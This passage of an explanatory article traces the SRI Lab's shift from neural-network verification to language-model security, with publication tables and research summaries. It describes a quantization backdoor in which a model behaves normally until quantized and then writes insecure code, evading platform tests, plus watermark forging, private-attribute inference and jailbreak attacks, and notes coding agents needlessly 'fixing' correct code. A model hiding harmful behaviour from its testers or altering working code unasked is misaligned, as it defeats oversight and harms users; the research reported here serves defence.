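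The same paper also uses regions built from five paraphrases of equal length, which are much larger than these balls and contain real sentences. On BERT-tiny, a much smaller language model, both heads in the first layer gave the same result on the small balls but different results on the paraphrase regions. As with safeNLP, what the proof could show about language depended on the choice of region.

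## Why did the SRI Lab turn from network verification to language-model security?

Since DeepT, most attempts to verify transformers have come from other groups. The SRI Lab now works mainly on language models, but it attacks, tests and constrains them instead of proving bounds on their outputs. Its website describes this focus but doesn't give a reason for it, so any explanation has to be inferred from the lab's publications, their dates and its members' careers.

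### The publication record

The counts below come from the computer science bibliography dblp's page for Martin T. Vechev, the lab's head, and cover conference and journal papers by year of publication. "Verification" covers papers on proofs about neural networks, certified training and the theory of both, but excludes randomized smoothing and certified fairness. "Language models" covers papers that mainly study, attack or use such models, including models that write code.

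| Year | All papers | Verification | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| 2019 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2020 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| 2022 | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 2024 | 23 | 2 | 14 |
| 2025, conferences to July | 17 | 2 | 12 |

The lab has published 30 papers on each topic, with 26 of the verification papers appearing by 2023 and 26 of the language-model papers after that. But verification never made up most of the lab's output. Even in 2021, it was the topic of only 7 of 16 papers, alongside work on quantum programming and computer networks. Language models are the topic of 26 of the 40 papers since 2024, so they have displaced other topics as well. The lab used to publish regularly on smart contracts and network configuration, but none of those 40 papers covers either topic.

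Preprints date the change more closely than conference papers, which come out months after the work is done. By the same rule, the lab posted six verification preprints in 2021, two in 2022, four in 2023, three in 2024 and none in 2025. In those years it posted 0, 2, 5, 21 and 20 preprints on language models.

In 2026 the SRI Lab presented eight papers in the main track of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The lab's front page also lists three papers for ICML, another leading machine learning conference, all about language models. The front page still includes robustness certification among the lab's interests, but the lab's *Safe Artificial Intelligence* page, which lists mostly verification papers, has none from after 2021.

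Only 14 of the lab's 26 recent language-model papers deal with security, privacy or watermarks. The others are about controlling what models write, measuring what they can do, or making them more efficient or better at a particular language.

### What the lab found about language models

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models Reddit comments and asked them to infer facts the writers had not stated, such as their age, income and home town. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. One comment hinted at its writer's location by complaining about a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. Earlier privacy research had concentrated on models repeating their training data, but this risk exists even if a model has memorized nothing about the writer. The group later used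 the same ability to protect privacy, by having one model guess the attributes and another rewrite the text to make the guesses fail.

Text watermarks are meant to show that a particular model wrote a text. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary the model favours at each step. Ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 100 favoured ones, and the chance that a detector counts 140 or more in such a text is below one in 100 million.

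That calculation holds only if nobody else can imitate the pattern. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that an attacker with ordinary access to a watermarked model could spend less than $50 to learn enough about the pattern to forge or remove the watermark, with an average success rate above 80%. Forgery may be the worse problem, since it lets someone attribute harmful text to a model that didn't write it. The lab later found that forged text carries its own statistical traces.

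*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) adapted watermarks to models that fill in tokens in any order. Such a model may choose a word before the preceding tokens exist, so the method averages the watermark's bias over the tokens that might fill those positions.

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Many sets of weights round to the same quantized model, so testing one version gives little evidence of how another behaves. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can behave normally at full precision and turn harmful, for instance by writing insecure code, once a user quantizes it. A platform that tests only the uploaded version would miss the harmful behavior. The lab found the same weakness in GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal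 computers, and in pruning, which removes weights.

MathArena, by Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), tests models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems are public, before they can enter training data. It found strong signs that models had already seen the problems of a 2024 American competition that many developers used as a benchmark. In a related study of the 2025 US Olympiad, where human judges graded full proofs, the best model got 25% of the points and the others got less than 5%. Newer models have far surpassed those scores, but the method of testing on fresh problems is still in use. Balunović names Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft among its users.

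The lab has also studied whether models recognise when code is already correct. According to a blog post it announced in March 2026, coding agents tried to "fix" such code more than half the time.

### What continued in Zurich

Verification research did not stop at once. TAPS, in May 2023, was followed by five more preprints:

- the study of how interval training changes weights (June 2023)
- the theory of single-neuron relaxations (November 2023)
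- Gaussian loss smoothing (March 2024)
- the CTBench comparison of training methods (June 2024)
- the theory of multi-neuron relaxations (October 2024)

Of the five papers, only Gaussian loss smoothing proposes a new training method. The other four explain or measure existing methods, so the lab had largely moved from building verifiers and training methods to studying why they fell short. The remaining work depended heavily on one researcher, Yuhao Mao, who is an author of all five papers. Mao has since co-written a 2026 preprint on compact Boolean networks, which compute with logic operations.

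The lab also continued its work on randomized smoothing. At ICML 2025 it showed that average certified radius, a standard score in that field, can be arbitrarily high for a useless classifier. The lab's autumn 2025 course still taught DeepPoly, branch and bound, and certified defences in October before it moved on to language-model attacks, watermarks and evaluation.

### Where the verification researchers went

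Gagandeep Singh co-wrote 11 of the 30 verification papers, including all four from 2019, but none after 2022. He became an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where Sasa Misailovic, another former member of the Zurich group, also works. The SRI Lab's page for its ERAN verifier lists Singh, at an Illinois address, as the contact for ELINA, the library that ERAN is built on.

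In Illinois, Singh's research still centred on verification, including ways to reuse proofs. A verifier normally has to begin again whenever a developer prunes or quantizes a network. *Proof transfer for fast certification of multiple approximate neural networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents a method that stores templates, which are shapes at a middle layer from which the remaining layers provably give the right answer. If all the values that a perturbed image can produce at that layer fit inside a template, the verifier can stop there. For a modified network, the method adjusts the templates and checks them again, then reuses them for many perturbations. This made verification with DeepZ up to 4.1 times faster. Singh had previously worked with the Zurich lab on using similar templates to share proofs between perturbations of one network.

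His group at Illinois also developed ConstraintFlow, which checks the verifier's own rules. The group later turned to language models too, but it kept looking for proofs, and developed BEAVER and Lumos to give guarantees about these models.

Most of the others went into companies, according to the SRI Lab's *Current Thesis Students and Interns*, a page that also lists former members.

| Researcher | Verification work in Zurich | Later position |
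|---|---|---|
| Mark Niklas Müller | PRIMA, MN-BaB, SABR | Co-founder of LogicStar |
| Mislav Balunović | DeepG, COLT | Co-founder of Invariant Labs |
| Matthew Mirman | DiffAI | Founder of anarchy.ai |
| Petar Tsankov | AI2 | Co-founder of LatticeFlow |
| Pavol Bielik | Verification of generative models | Co-founder of LatticeFlow |
| Dana Drachsler-Cohen | AI2 | Assistant professor at the Technion in Israel |
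| Timon Gehr | AI2, DeepZ, DeepPoly | Senior scientist at the SRI Lab |

LogicStar builds software agents that reproduce and fix bugs. Vechev advises the company, according to INSAIT, the Bulgarian research institute he founded. Invariant Labs worked on the security of AI agents until the security company Snyk bought it, and Balunović later joined INSAIT to work on AI for mathematics. LatticeFlow AI worked with ETH Zurich and INSAIT to develop COMPL-AI, a set of tests that translates the EU's AI Act into technical requirements for language models.

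### Weighing the reasons

The closest thing to a stated motive is in *ETH Spin-Off* (2024), from Invariant Labs, one of these companies. It announces that the founders want to "bring this research expertise to the problem of AI Agent security". This explains what the founders wanted to do next, but why the lab as a whole changed direction has to be inferred.

The spread of capable language models is probably the main reason. The lab's output on them rose sharply in the two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Singh's group in Illinois moved in the same direction even though its circumstances were different. The change was also easier for this lab than for many others because it already had experience with language models. Vechev had published on code completion with statistical language models in 2014, and work on LMQL, which appeared as a preprint in December 2022, must have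 begun before ChatGPT came out.

Slower progress in certified training may have made it easier for the lab to move away from network verification. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy rose by only about two percentage points between CROWN-IBP in 2019 and SABR in 2022. The lab's turn towards theory and benchmarks fits this explanation. But newer methods were still making clear gains at 2/255, and a lack of progress on a problem can also attract researchers. The lab's verification preprints fell from six in 2021 to two in 2022, before ChatGPT, which might suggest that interest was already fading, but these numbers are small and the count rose back to four in 2023.

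The success of α,β-CROWN explains less of the shift. It may well have discouraged the lab from entering the competition again after MN-BaB came second in 2022, because keeping up would have taken years of engineering. But research on certified training also declined, and such research didn't depend on winning, because a lab can train networks and check them with someone else's verifier.

Departures had a clearer effect on how much verification work the lab could do. After Singh left, Müller became the central figure and co-wrote seven of the eight verification papers published from 2023 on. Then he too turned to software agents. But departures do not explain why people still in Zurich changed topics. Jovanović moved from the paradox of certified training to watermarks. Balunović, who had developed COLT, co-wrote the study of personal attributes before he started a company. Robin Staab, the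 study's first author, had earlier worked on certifying networks that compute their output by repeating one step until the result settles.

A lack of funding seems unlikely to have forced the change. *Certified Training*, the 2023 conference paper on SABR, lists funding from a grant called SafeAI, for certified safe, fair and robust AI, and from a European project on secure and safe AI. So funders were still paying for certification when the lab's language-model research began to grow.

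### What carried over and what the lab dropped

The lab continued to reason about whole sets in its work on constrained decoding. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) deals with models that may write the end of a program before the middle. At every step, the decoder checks whether the set of all texts that could result from filling the gaps overlaps the set of syntactically valid programs. If they don't overlap, it rejects the model's last choice. As in AI2, one check covers a whole set, but here the check is exact and concerns the text rather than the weights.

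Some of the logic of proof carried over too. To detect hallucinations, Mündler and colleagues looked for pairs of sentences in which a model contradicts itself. The two sentences cannot both be true, so a genuine contradiction proves there is an error, even without a correct answer to check against. They found contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote in their tests. Another language model has to detect the contradictions, though, and it can be wrong.

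MixAT (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial training again, this time to teach language models to refuse harmful requests. It combines reworded requests with small continuous changes to their embeddings. SABR similarly combined two steps, but its second step used interval bounds, while MixAT's is another attack. With MixAT, at least one of the attacks tried succeeded on fewer than 20% of harmful requests, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences.

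In this work, the lab dropped bound propagation through the network, and with it any guarantee for every input in a region. Its watermark detectors can limit the rate of false alarms, and its decoders can guarantee valid syntax, but neither can rule out that a small change to a prompt will make the model give a harmful answer.
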